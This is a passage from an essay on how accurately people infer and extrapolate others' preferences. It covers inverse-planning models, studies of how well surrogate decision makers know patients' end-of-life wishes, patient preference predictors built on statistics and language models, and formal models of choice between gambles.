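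Goldman supports this with a question that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travellers who both reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says that the second traveller is more upset. They probably imagine missing the flight themselves, since it seems unlikely that they have all learned a law about near misses. Simulation would also explain why people's own condition affects their predictions about others. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers lost without food or water, and people who had just exercised were more likely to say that the hikers would suffer mainly from thirst.

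Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied with cases in which people predict others' behaviour wrongly. In one experiment, shoppers who compared several identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right. People who hear about the experiment don't expect this. If they were simulating the shoppers' decision with their own decision-making, they should have reproduced the bias, whereas people using a theory that doesn't include the bias would miss it. Defenders of simulation answer that hearing about a row of stockings is different from standing in front of one, so the simulation started from the wrong inputs. That may be true, but almost any wrong prediction could be explained this way, which makes the simulation account harder to test.

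Goldman later accepted a mixture of simulation and theory, which the evidence seems to support. Someone who simulates Ann still needs another way to learn which of her beliefs to pretend to have. The two methods also lead to different errors in extrapolation. If Fred simulates a person very unlike himself, he will tend to conclude that they would want, on reflection, what he would want, whereas using a theory may lead him to make the same mistake about everybody.

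The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that both accounts give beliefs and desires too large a part. On her pluralist view, people predict each other in many ways, often without attributing any beliefs. A passenger expects the bus driver to stop at the next bus stop because that is what bus drivers do. Fred expects a shy colleague to leave the party early, and Ann to order coffee because she always does. Traits, roles, habits and social norms are enough for these predictions. Children's behaviour supports her view, since three-year-olds who fail the test with the moved toy still anticipate much of what their parents will do at bedtime. Even Dennett's Ella is partly predictable in this way, because her interpreters know that she likes to talk about football on Mondays.

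A defender of the belief-desire model can reply that such rules are shortcuts, and that the passenger could explain the driver's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires if asked. Even if that's true, Andrews could still be right about how the passenger made the prediction. Extrapolation depends less on which method people use most than on which methods still work when circumstances change. The rule about bus drivers doesn't help predict what this driver would want if she learned that the next stop was on fire, and Ann's habit of ordering coffee doesn't show whether she would still want it after reading about how it affects her sleep. Predicting these preferences requires some idea of why the driver stops and why Ann drinks coffee.

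Another shortcut is to predict someone's next state of mind from their present one. The psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir used people's repeated reports of their emotions to calculate how often each emotion followed each of the others. They then asked other people to estimate how likely each change was, and the estimates matched the real frequencies well. They found the same in a much larger set of about two million emotion reports from a website.

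Thornton and Tamir placed each emotion on four dimensions: how pleasant it is, how strongly it affects dealings with other people, how much it involves thinking rather than raw feeling, and how far it belongs to the human mind rather than to the body. People generally estimated that someone was more likely to move between two states that were close together on these dimensions. This closeness didn't explain all of their accuracy, so they also seem to know something about the order in which feelings come. The model is coarse, since four numbers replace nearly everything about a state of mind. But it describes how feelings usually change, and someone who knows that anger tends to fade into calm still can't tell what Fred would want to do about Steve once he was calm.

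### Inferring a preference from a choice

Cognitive scientists have turned the belief-desire model into a mathematical model that a computer can run. Their method, called inverse planning, uses what a person did to work out what they probably wanted. It reverses ordinary planning, which works out what a person should do to get what they want.

Suppose Ann walks past a nearby café to one further away. The walk to the near café takes 1 unit of effort, and the walk to the far one takes 3. Visiting the café she prefers is worth 6 units of effort to her, and visiting the other is worth 3. Before we see her walk, we think she is equally likely to prefer either café.

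We also need a rule for how her preferences lead to a choice. If she always took the best option, a single odd choice would refute whatever we believed about her. Researchers therefore often use a noisy-rational model, in which better options are chosen more often, but not always. The usual formula gives each option a weight of e^(β × value) and divides it by the sum of the weights of all the options:

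P(option) = e^(β × value of option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all options

Here the value is what the visit is worth minus the cost of the walk. The number β, called the sensitivity, sets how reliably Ann takes the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

| | Value of near café | Value of far café | Chance that she goes to the far one |
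|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the far café | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.731 |
| She prefers the near café | 6 − 1 = 5 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.007 |

Bayes' rule then turns these chances into a conclusion about Ann. The probability of each hypothesis after seeing her walk is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the chance of the walk if the hypothesis is true:

P(preference | action) ∝ P(action | preference) × P(preference)

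Both preferences started at one half, so the probability that Ann prefers the far café is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.007), or about 0.99.

We can be this confident because the far café is harder to reach. If Ann had gone to the near café instead, we would have been only 79% confident that she preferred it, because people sometimes settle for their second choice when it is close. Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues call this everyday reasoning about costs and rewards the naive utility calculus, and they think even young children use it. Our confidence also depends on β. With β = 0.5 the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.89, and with β = 0 we learn nothing from Ann's walk.

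### How well inverse planning matches people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this about strangers. In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving across a grid that contained a wall and three marked goals. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused at various points, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the computer models, each step carried a small penalty, so the alien would tend to take a short route, and it chose its steps according to the noisy-rational formula.

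The best model also allowed the alien to change its goal now and then. Across 99 different clips, its probabilities correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings. The correlation was 0.82 for a model in which the alien kept a single goal. But it was 0.96 for a simple rule that used only the alien's latest step and chose whichever goal that step had brought it closer to. A pluralist could fairly point out that viewers didn't need to think about plans in most of the clips.

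The simple rule and the best model gave different results for the clips in which the wall had a gap. The quickest route to goal B, on the far side of the wall, ran through the gap, so walking round the wall instead was evidence that the alien's goal was not B. A little later the alien's steps led equally towards A and B, and the simple rule gave the two goals about equal probability. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as did the best model. The viewers were apparently taking into account that the alien would have gone through the gap earlier if it had wanted B.

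In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The model with changing goals correlated at 0.95 with their ratings, the simple rule at 0.91 and the model with a single goal at 0.57.

The third experiment is the most relevant to extrapolation, because people had to apply what they had learned about an alien to a new situation. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people one or more complete paths by the same alien and asked which of two routes it would take from a different starting point. Some aliens had made a detour through the same empty square every time, which suggested that they wanted to visit it on the way. The predictions of a model that allowed for one such stop had a correlation of 0.96 with people's answers. The correlation was 0.54 for the simple rule, extended to make this kind of prediction,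 and −0.03 for the model with a single goal and no stops. The direction someone last moved is nearly enough to guess where they are going now, but it is much less useful for guessing what they would do from somewhere else.

These correlations are impressive, but they measure agreement with the viewers' average judgements. They don't measure whether the viewers were right, since the aliens had no real goals. Averaging also hides how much individual viewers disagreed. The model that allowed changing goals fit best in the first two experiments, while the one that allowed stops along the way fit best in the third. The best-fitting value of β also varied, from 0.5 in the second experiment to 5 in the third, so a researcher could not have relied on a value from one task in another. The experimenters did use cross-validation, which penalises a model for fitting quirks of the data, so it is unlikely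 that the better models did better only because they were more flexible.

### Mistaken beliefs

The aliens could see the whole grid, so the models didn't need to represent the aliens' beliefs. People often base their choices on mistaken beliefs, as Fred did. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to cover such choices.

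In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots on campus. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round the corner of a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen observers judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appeared in the scene. They also judged that he had set out believing it was probably in the far spot.

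The 2017 model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying three probabilities for each hypothesis about the student. These are the chance that he would see what he saw from where he stood, the chance that seeing it would change his beliefs in a particular way, and the chance that he would then walk as he did, given those beliefs and his desires. A model in which the student always knows where the trucks are can't reproduce the observers' reasoning, because it can't represent a mistaken belief. Baker and colleagues also compared their model with one that linked the student's movements directly to ratings of his beliefs and desires. They report that the full model matched people's judgements accurately in two experiments and that the comparisons showed the value of each part.

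Allowing for mistaken beliefs makes conclusions about preferences less certain. Suppose that, whichever café Ann prefers, there is a 10% chance that she wrongly thinks the near one is closed. A visit to a closed café is worth nothing, so if she prefers the near café but thinks it is closed, she expects −1 from going there and 0 from going to the far one. She then goes to the far one 73% of the time. Including this possibility lowers the probability that she prefers the far café from 0.99 to about 0.91. We could add other possibilities, such as that she is meeting a friend there or wants the exercise. We can't determine from her walk alone which of these to include, because inferring what she wants always requires assumptions about how she might be mistaken.

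### What Ann would want if the café were closed

Suppose that the far café has closed and Ann doesn't know. The earlier, simpler version of the model, without the mistaken belief about the near café, predicts about a 72% chance that she will set off for the far one tomorrow. To extrapolate her preference, we replace her false belief with the truth and change nothing else. The far café is now worth nothing to her and the walk there still subtracts 3, for a total of −3. The near one is worth 2 if it is her second choice and 5 if it is her favourite. Either way, she would want to go to the near café.

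*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used inverse planning to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed. The paper predicted behaviour, but the same calculation applies to the closed café, where the change is in what Ann knows about her surroundings.

The extrapolation is more certain here than the inference about which café Ann prefers. The near café is a better choice than the closed one whichever she prefers, so a mistake about her favourite would not change the prediction. But the prediction's reliability depends partly on our assumption that her second choice is worth 3 to her, which her walk did not test. If she disliked the near café and a visit were worth only 0.5, the effort of walking there, which we set at 1, would outweigh the benefit, and she would do better to stay at home. She would still have walked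 past it on her way to the far one, as we saw her do. To find out which is true, we would have to see what she does when her favourite is unavailable, or ask her.

The calculation also assumes that learning about the closure changes what Ann believes but not what she likes. Baker and colleagues make a similar assumption in the food-truck study, where the student's beliefs can change as he walks but his desires stay fixed. This is reasonable for someone looking for lunch, but much less so for someone who spends fifty years learning and thinking, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, because what they like would probably change along with what they believe.

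## How accurate people are at predicting one another

The grid experiments couldn't show whether the viewers were right about the aliens. Researchers test how well people understand each other by asking one person a question, asking someone else to predict the answer, and comparing the prediction with the answer. Several well-known results look much less impressive beside a baseline.

### Projecting one's own view

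An easy way to predict what someone thinks is to assume they agree with you. Psychologists call this projection and have often treated it as a bias. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House) reported four studies in which people thought that their own responses were relatively common and that different responses revealed more about the personality of whoever gave them.

Projection isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose Fred has no idea how many islanders like a new drink, so he treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If he then tries the drink and likes it, he should raise his estimate of the share from one half to two thirds, because he is more likely to like it if most islanders do. Steve starts with the same assumption but dislikes the drink, so he should lower his estimate to one third. Neither man has reasoned badly from what he knows, yet each thinks he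 is in the majority, much like the people in the false consensus studies.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested when projecting one's own attitudes onto others makes predictions more accurate. He had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. He then calculated how much weight each person should have put on their own attitudes, given what else they knew about the target. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting their spouses. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes.

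How much people should project their own preferences onto someone else depends on how similar the two are likely to be. Suppose people rate seaside holidays from 1 to 7, with an average of 4, and the ratings of husbands and wives are equally spread out and correlate at 0.5. A woman who gives a rating of 7, and knows nothing specific about her husband's tastes, should predict that he will give 4 + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 5.5. For a random stranger she should predict 4, whatever her own rating. If she predicted 6 for both, she would be projecting slightly too much onto her husband and far too much onto the stranger.

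She presumably knows specific things about her husband, which ought to improve on 5.5. Hoch found that people had trouble identifying such information and using it consistently. Many overestimated how much others agreed with them, but would still have predicted more accurately by relying more on their own preferences, because what they used instead was a worse guide.

Even well-judged projection has an important limit as a way to extrapolate preferences, because it can be accurate without any knowledge of how the other person differs from the predictor. A wife who assumes that her husband agrees with her on everything will be right only when he does. Her hit rate may be high, but it measures how similar they are.

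Some disagreements also come from reading the question differently. If someone asks whether Ann likes spicy food, she may think of ginger while Fred thinks of raw chillies. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* describes experiments in which the effect was larger for a general version of a question than for a specific one. People who chose differently had often interpreted the options differently, and people tended to make the same choice when the experimenters led them to interpret the options the same way. Fred could therefore be wrong about Ann's answer even if he knows exactly which foods she likes.

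We can know what someone chose without knowing how they feel about the other options. Orhun and Urminsky, in *Conditional Projection*, give the example of a woman whose colleague supported John McCain for president in 2008. She knows that he rates McCain above Barack Obama, but he might loathe Obama or quite like him. The difference would matter if McCain had dropped out and she wanted to know how her colleague would feel about Obama winning. Orhun and Urminsky studied how people's own opinions of the options affect their guesses in such cases.

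### How well couples know each other's wishes

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. Each person rated how important 11 things would be to their partner in the last six months of life, such as not dying alone or being free of pain. They also predicted their partner's answers to three questions about medical treatment. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well.

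On average, participants predicted 5.1 of their partner's 11 ratings exactly, or 46%. They placed 8.6 of the 11 on the right side of the scale, important or unimportant. But many of those could have been guessed by someone who had never met the partner, because more than 90% of people thought it important to be able to communicate and to feed themselves.

On the three treatment questions, people predicted an average of 1.9 of their partner's answers correctly. In the whole sample, 63.3% wanted doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart stopped in their current state of health, 94.6% wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain their mental capacity, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness in return for relief from unbearable symptoms. Anyone who always predicted the most popular answer would therefore have averaged about 2.2. Despite decades of living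 together, the partners had no advantage over a stranger who knew the survey results, although the comparison is a little unfair to them because they could answer "don't know" and got no point when they did.

People who felt they knew their partner's wishes were more often right than those who didn't. But far too many people felt that way, and Meier and colleagues worry that couples who think they already know each other's wishes will see little reason to discuss them.

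### Why the errors are hard to notice

These results seem to conflict with the everyday impression that people predict each other very well. One reason for the impression is that most everyday predictions are easy. Suppose Fred makes 100 predictions about Ann in a week. Of these, 90 are about things on which nearly everyone is alike (she will stop at a red light, and she won't want to eat spoiled food), and he gets 98% of them right. The other 10 are about things on which people differ, and he gets 60% of them right. His overall hit rate is 94%, but he does only slightly better than a coin flip on the questions that require knowing Ann.

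Social norms make many of the predictions easy, since Ann can use a norm to decide what to do and Fred can use the same norm to predict it. Stereotypes can also help. A belief that people of Ann's age dislike loud restaurants may improve Fred's guess if it is true of most of them, but it makes his guess worse if it is false, or if he keeps trusting it after Ann has suggested a loud restaurant three times.

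People also correct each other's wrong guesses. If Fred brings Ann coffee and she would rather have tea, she can say so, and they lose only a minute. He may not even remember it as a failed prediction. People fix so many errors in conversation that they rarely find out how often their first guess was wrong. In medicine, however, the patient sometimes can't speak to correct a wrong guess.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

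When a patient loses the capacity to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often the patient's spouse or adult child. In most American states, the surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. This standard formally requires extrapolation, because a patient in a coma has no current opinion about dialysis, and the surrogate has to work out what the patient would choose if they could understand their condition.

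A patient in a coma can't say whether a surrogate has predicted their wishes correctly, so researchers give hypothetical scenarios to patients who can still decide. For example, patients are asked to imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a ventilator, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake up. They say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts their answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed the 16 studies that had done this, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate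 than either.

A hit rate of 68% sounds like modest but real knowledge of the patient. Whether it is depends on how much patients differ. Another study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put four hypothetical stroke decisions to 200 pairs. In one of them, the choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have scored 97.5%. The published counts allow the same comparison for two of the other decisions:

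| Patient's choice | Surrogates' hit rate | Hit rate of the most common answer | Patients with the less common wish whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Joining a standard trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The last column is the most discouraging. Surrogates are supposed to be useful because they know when a patient is unusual, but here they usually failed to recognise it.

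The researchers used a statistic called kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what would happen by chance if patients and surrogates each gave their answers at the same overall rates but without any connection between them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first decision, 195 patients and 195 surrogates said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), which is about 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. This was the highest kappa of the four decisions. For the fourth, about joining a trial with a more flexible design, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did about as well as if each had been paired with a random patient.

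One could object that predicting the most common answer requires asking everybody first. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, largely avoided this problem by basing a rule on separate polls of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It uses no information about the individual. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%.

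The three researchers suspect that both scores are higher than 68% because these scenarios were easier. They had left out scenarios involving health states for which they had no public opinion data. The tie therefore doesn't show that the rule would do as well in the ambiguous cases where families most need help. It also doesn't show that the rule and the surrogates were right about the same patients. A surrogate who knows that her father wants every possible treatment for religious reasons has information that the rule lacks, and combining her judgment with the rule might work better than using either alone.

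In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) found that surrogates predicted patients' choices no more accurately than a model that simply predicted the most common preference. The comparison covered four treatments in nine imagined illnesses.

### Whether writing wishes down helps

An obvious remedy is for patients to record their wishes in an advance directive while they still can. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested this in a randomised trial with 401 patients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates. Of the surrogates, 62% were spouses and 29% were children. (The study by Smucker and colleagues, which Ditto also worked on, appears to use the same 401 pairs, so the two results are not independent.) One group of surrogates predicted the patients' wishes without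 help. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had filled in, about either specific scenarios or general values, and two of those groups also discussed it with the patient.

None of the four versions significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or any illness. Where the patient had no directive before the trial, discussion made surrogates feel that they understood the patient better and made both people more comfortable. This is worrying because a daughter who becomes more confident without predicting any better may be less willing to listen to someone who remembers her father's wishes differently.

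Some smaller studies are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had previously discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. This is only a correlation, and families who talk about death may understand each other better anyway. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient discussing values with a member of the research team. Ditto and colleagues' trial is larger and randomised, so it deserves more weight, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of conversation would help.

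Surrogates also don't always try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers told family members to use substituted judgment. A son who agrees to a ventilator for his mother may know that she would have refused it.

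### How stable the patients' own wishes are

The noise ceiling applies here too, because surrogates can't reliably predict an answer that the patient would change by next month. A review by Auriemma and colleagues, as summarised in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found that most people's wishes about end-of-life care stay the same over time and as their health changes, but that roughly 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. That figure is a share of patients rather than answers, so we can't compare it directly with the surrogates' 68% accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also claims that surrogates do no better than chance. This is true of some of the stroke decisions, but the general claim conflicts with the larger review.

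People's preferences can change within a single session. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five medical scenarios to train a mock-up of an AI agent that would one day decide for them. Nine revised at least one stated preference. After the fourth scenario, one participant sharply lowered two ratings of how they would trade off pain and cost, explaining that resuscitation would be a burden that merely prolonged life. This change looks more like someone working out what they want than random variation, though the group was very small and the researchers had not set out to measure stability.

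A stable wish can also rest on a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,469 people aged 58 or over, using the same Swiss survey as the study of couples. Those who overestimated how many people survive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) were more likely to want it. The study can't show that the false belief caused the wish, since people who want to live may also be more hopeful about the odds. But if the belief did cause the wish, some of these people are in the same position as Fred when he asked for box A. A wife who correctly predicts that her husband would ask for CPR is counted as accurate, even if he would refuse it once he knew the survival rate.

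### Computed predictors of patients' wishes

If a crude rule can predict a patient's preferences as accurately as the people closest to them, a better rule might be more accurate. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. A large survey would record what treatment people would want in various scenarios, along with facts about them such as age, education, religion, health and general values. A statistical model would estimate how these facts relate to preferences. Doctors could then enter an incapacitated patient's details and get the probability that someone like this would want the treatment.

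Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group. If 90% of people like Ann would refuse a ventilator, that is evidence that Ann would too, but it isn't *her* reason for refusing. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires or interviews, and then ask it what the patient would want.

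Nobody has yet built and formally tested the P4 as they describe it, but a simpler predictor now exists. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 people in the Swiss survey to predict whether each person would want CPR. One version of their model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. All three versions did better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

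The 70.6% accuracy is an improvement on partners' predictions, but a smaller one on guessing with no knowledge of the person. In the sample of couples from the same survey, 63.3% wanted CPR, so always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time. If the larger sample is similar, the information about each person added about seven percentage points. Comparing 70.6% with the surrogates' 68% in the older review is even less informative, because those surrogates were answering different questions.

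In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients they created from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments, which differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. It did better when the two treatments were more obviously different. The main weakness is that the patients were synthetic, so their choices can only be as complicated as the procedure that generated them, and no real patient confirmed a prediction.

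Language models may also be the wrong tool for learning from a handful of choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether they could predict how individual people would decide who should receive a donated kidney. Giving the models 20 of a person's decisions as examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people were also allowed to be undecided, so the examples evidently contained enough information about the person that the language models failed to use.

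### Objections from autonomy

Even an accurate predictor might fail to respect the patient. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind their preferences, and that a language model can't do this. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that if you care about a patient's autonomy, it helps to know whether he would want treatment in a coma, even if you don't know why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to assess, such as a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

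The reply seems right when the question is exactly the one Grandpa had a view on. But extrapolation often has to go beyond such cases, and then the reason for his view matters for accuracy as well as for respect. He might accept a ventilator that left him able to write if he dreaded being unable to talk to his family, but might refuse it if he dreaded being a burden. An old email could help show which he dreaded, though a model may cite an email that had no influence on its prediction.

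Starke and Jox also worry that a personalised model would default to the views most common in its general training data, and so give a patient with unusual wishes the majority's answer. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can test for and perhaps fix. That is fair, but the stroke table shows how easily a high average score could hide the problem, so a test would have to report accuracy separately for patients whose wishes are uncommon.

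Other critics doubt the data, because people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues agree that they do, but point out that people also feel pressure to seem devout or family-minded when they fill in an advance directive. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) raises a harder problem. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders telling doctors not to resuscitate them, which reflects both cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A predictor trained on such records would learn the pattern but not how much of it comes from each cause. Someone who refuses to sign because they suspect the hospital of giving up on them might well sign if they trusted it.

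Some critics think that a predictor used to overrule families should be demonstrably more accurate than they are. Earp and colleagues accept that this would make the case for predictors strongest, but they argue that an equally accurate one would still help patients who have no family, and might relieve relatives who feel that the whole decision rests on them. In interviews described in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported such predictors, though many thought that surrogates should have the final say. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than what the patient would have chosen.

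Accuracy can't settle this disagreement, because patients may care about who decides as well as what is decided. A woman could reasonably prefer that her husband decide for her, even if his accuracy is 68% and a computer's is 75%. If she said so beforehand, following the computer would violate one of her preferences to satisfy another.

### How far a friend should extrapolate

Many of surrogates' decisions probably require only what Yudkowsky calls a short-distance extrapolation, one the person would readily accept. A patient who woke for ten minutes and heard the prognosis could often say what they wanted. Even so, people who had known the patient for decades were wrong about a third of the time, and often did no better than someone who knew only what most patients want.

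Yudkowsky thinks that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too unreliable at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He allows exceptions, such as parents deciding for children, and he doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligent AI, which he thinks calls for different precautions. The studies of surrogates support his first reason quite strongly. They also suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to what a friend would agree to, since many people in the Swiss survey wrongly thought they knew their partner's wishes.

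The rule works because Fred can object, which an unconscious patient can't do. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, in a response that Earp and colleagues discuss, suggest using a P4 to fill in a draft advance directive while the person is still well. The person can then approve or change each answer, and so correct a wrong prediction before it leads to an unwanted operation. But somebody who overestimates how many people survive CPR might approve a draft that includes it. To find out whether they would still want CPR if they knew more, someone has to tell them the survival rate and ask again.

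## What formal models of choice gain from added detail

Surrogates know far more about a patient than any rule uses, yet they often predicted the patient's wishes no better than a rule did. Choices between gambles offer a cleaner test of how much extra detail should help. A few numbers describe a gamble completely, people can make hundreds of such choices in an hour, and economists and psychologists have been writing formulas for these choices for almost 300 years. Researchers can therefore add detail to a model one piece at a time and measure how much each piece improves its predictions.

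### Pricing a gamble

Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value, which is the average payout over many such tickets, is $10. According to expected utility theory, people weight each prize by its probability, but what they weight is how much the money is worth to them:

value = p × u(x₁) + (1 − p) × u(x₂)

Here p is the probability of winning x₁, and x₂ is the other prize. The function u is the person's utility, commonly u(x) = x^α. If α is below 1, a second $100 is worth less to the person than the first, which makes them cautious about risk.

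Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, makes two changes. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and they treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they really are:

value = w(p) × v(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(x₂), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The function v has one exponent for gains and another for losses, while δ and γ describe how much people distort probabilities. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) fitted expected utility theory and a later version of prospect theory to data from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 gambles, the students had named the lowest sure payment they would prefer to the gamble. The best-fitting exponent for expected utility was 0.98. For prospect theory, the best-fitting values were 1.024 for the exponent on gains, 0.5 for δ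 and 0.525 for γ.

For our ticket, expected utility gives 0.1 × 100^0.98, or 9.12. Prospect theory turns the 10% chance into a weight of 0.136 and the $100 into 111.7, which gives 15.22. Fudenberg and colleagues use these values directly as the predicted prices:

| Ticket | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $9.12 | $15.22 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $82.08 | $68.48 |

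(Strictly, the price should be the sure sum that has the same utility as the ticket. That would move these figures by up to $8 but leave the pattern the same.)

In prospect theory, the same person can overpay for a long shot and underpay for a near certainty. Expected utility with a single exponent can't produce this, because an exponent below 1 lowers both prices and an exponent above 1 raises both. The fitted exponents are all close to 1, so nearly all of prospect theory's advantage here comes from how it distorts probabilities.

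### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

Fudenberg and colleagues compared the theories by the average squared difference between predicted and actual prices. This error was 103.81 for a naive rule that always predicts the expected value, 99.67 for expected utility and 67.38 for prospect theory. How good 67.38 is depends on the lowest error any model could achieve.

They estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table, which predicts the average price that other students gave for the same gamble. Its error was 65.58. No formula that sees only the prizes and probabilities can do much better, because students disagree about what the same gamble is worth. A model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

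completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

For prospect theory this is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. For expected utility it is 11%.

A theory can be 95% complete and still predict individuals badly. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 10.2 for the naive rule, 8.2 for prospect theory and 8.1 for the lookup table. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between students and from their own inconsistency. The noise ceilings for surveys included only a person's inconsistency as noise, whereas the lookup table's ceiling also includes every lasting difference between Ann and the average student. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that better predictions would need new information, such as how the same person priced other gambles.

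Completeness varied a lot between tasks. In one, people chose among three actions in a game they had never seen. The model assumed a mixture of players, some of whom choose at random while others reason one or more steps ahead about their opponents. It was 68% complete on one set of games, 67% on another and 97% on a third. But in every game it predicted the best action against an opponent who moves at random, so the deeper levels of reasoning changed none of its predictions. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports that a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, so those theories evidently missed some predictable patterns in how people choose.

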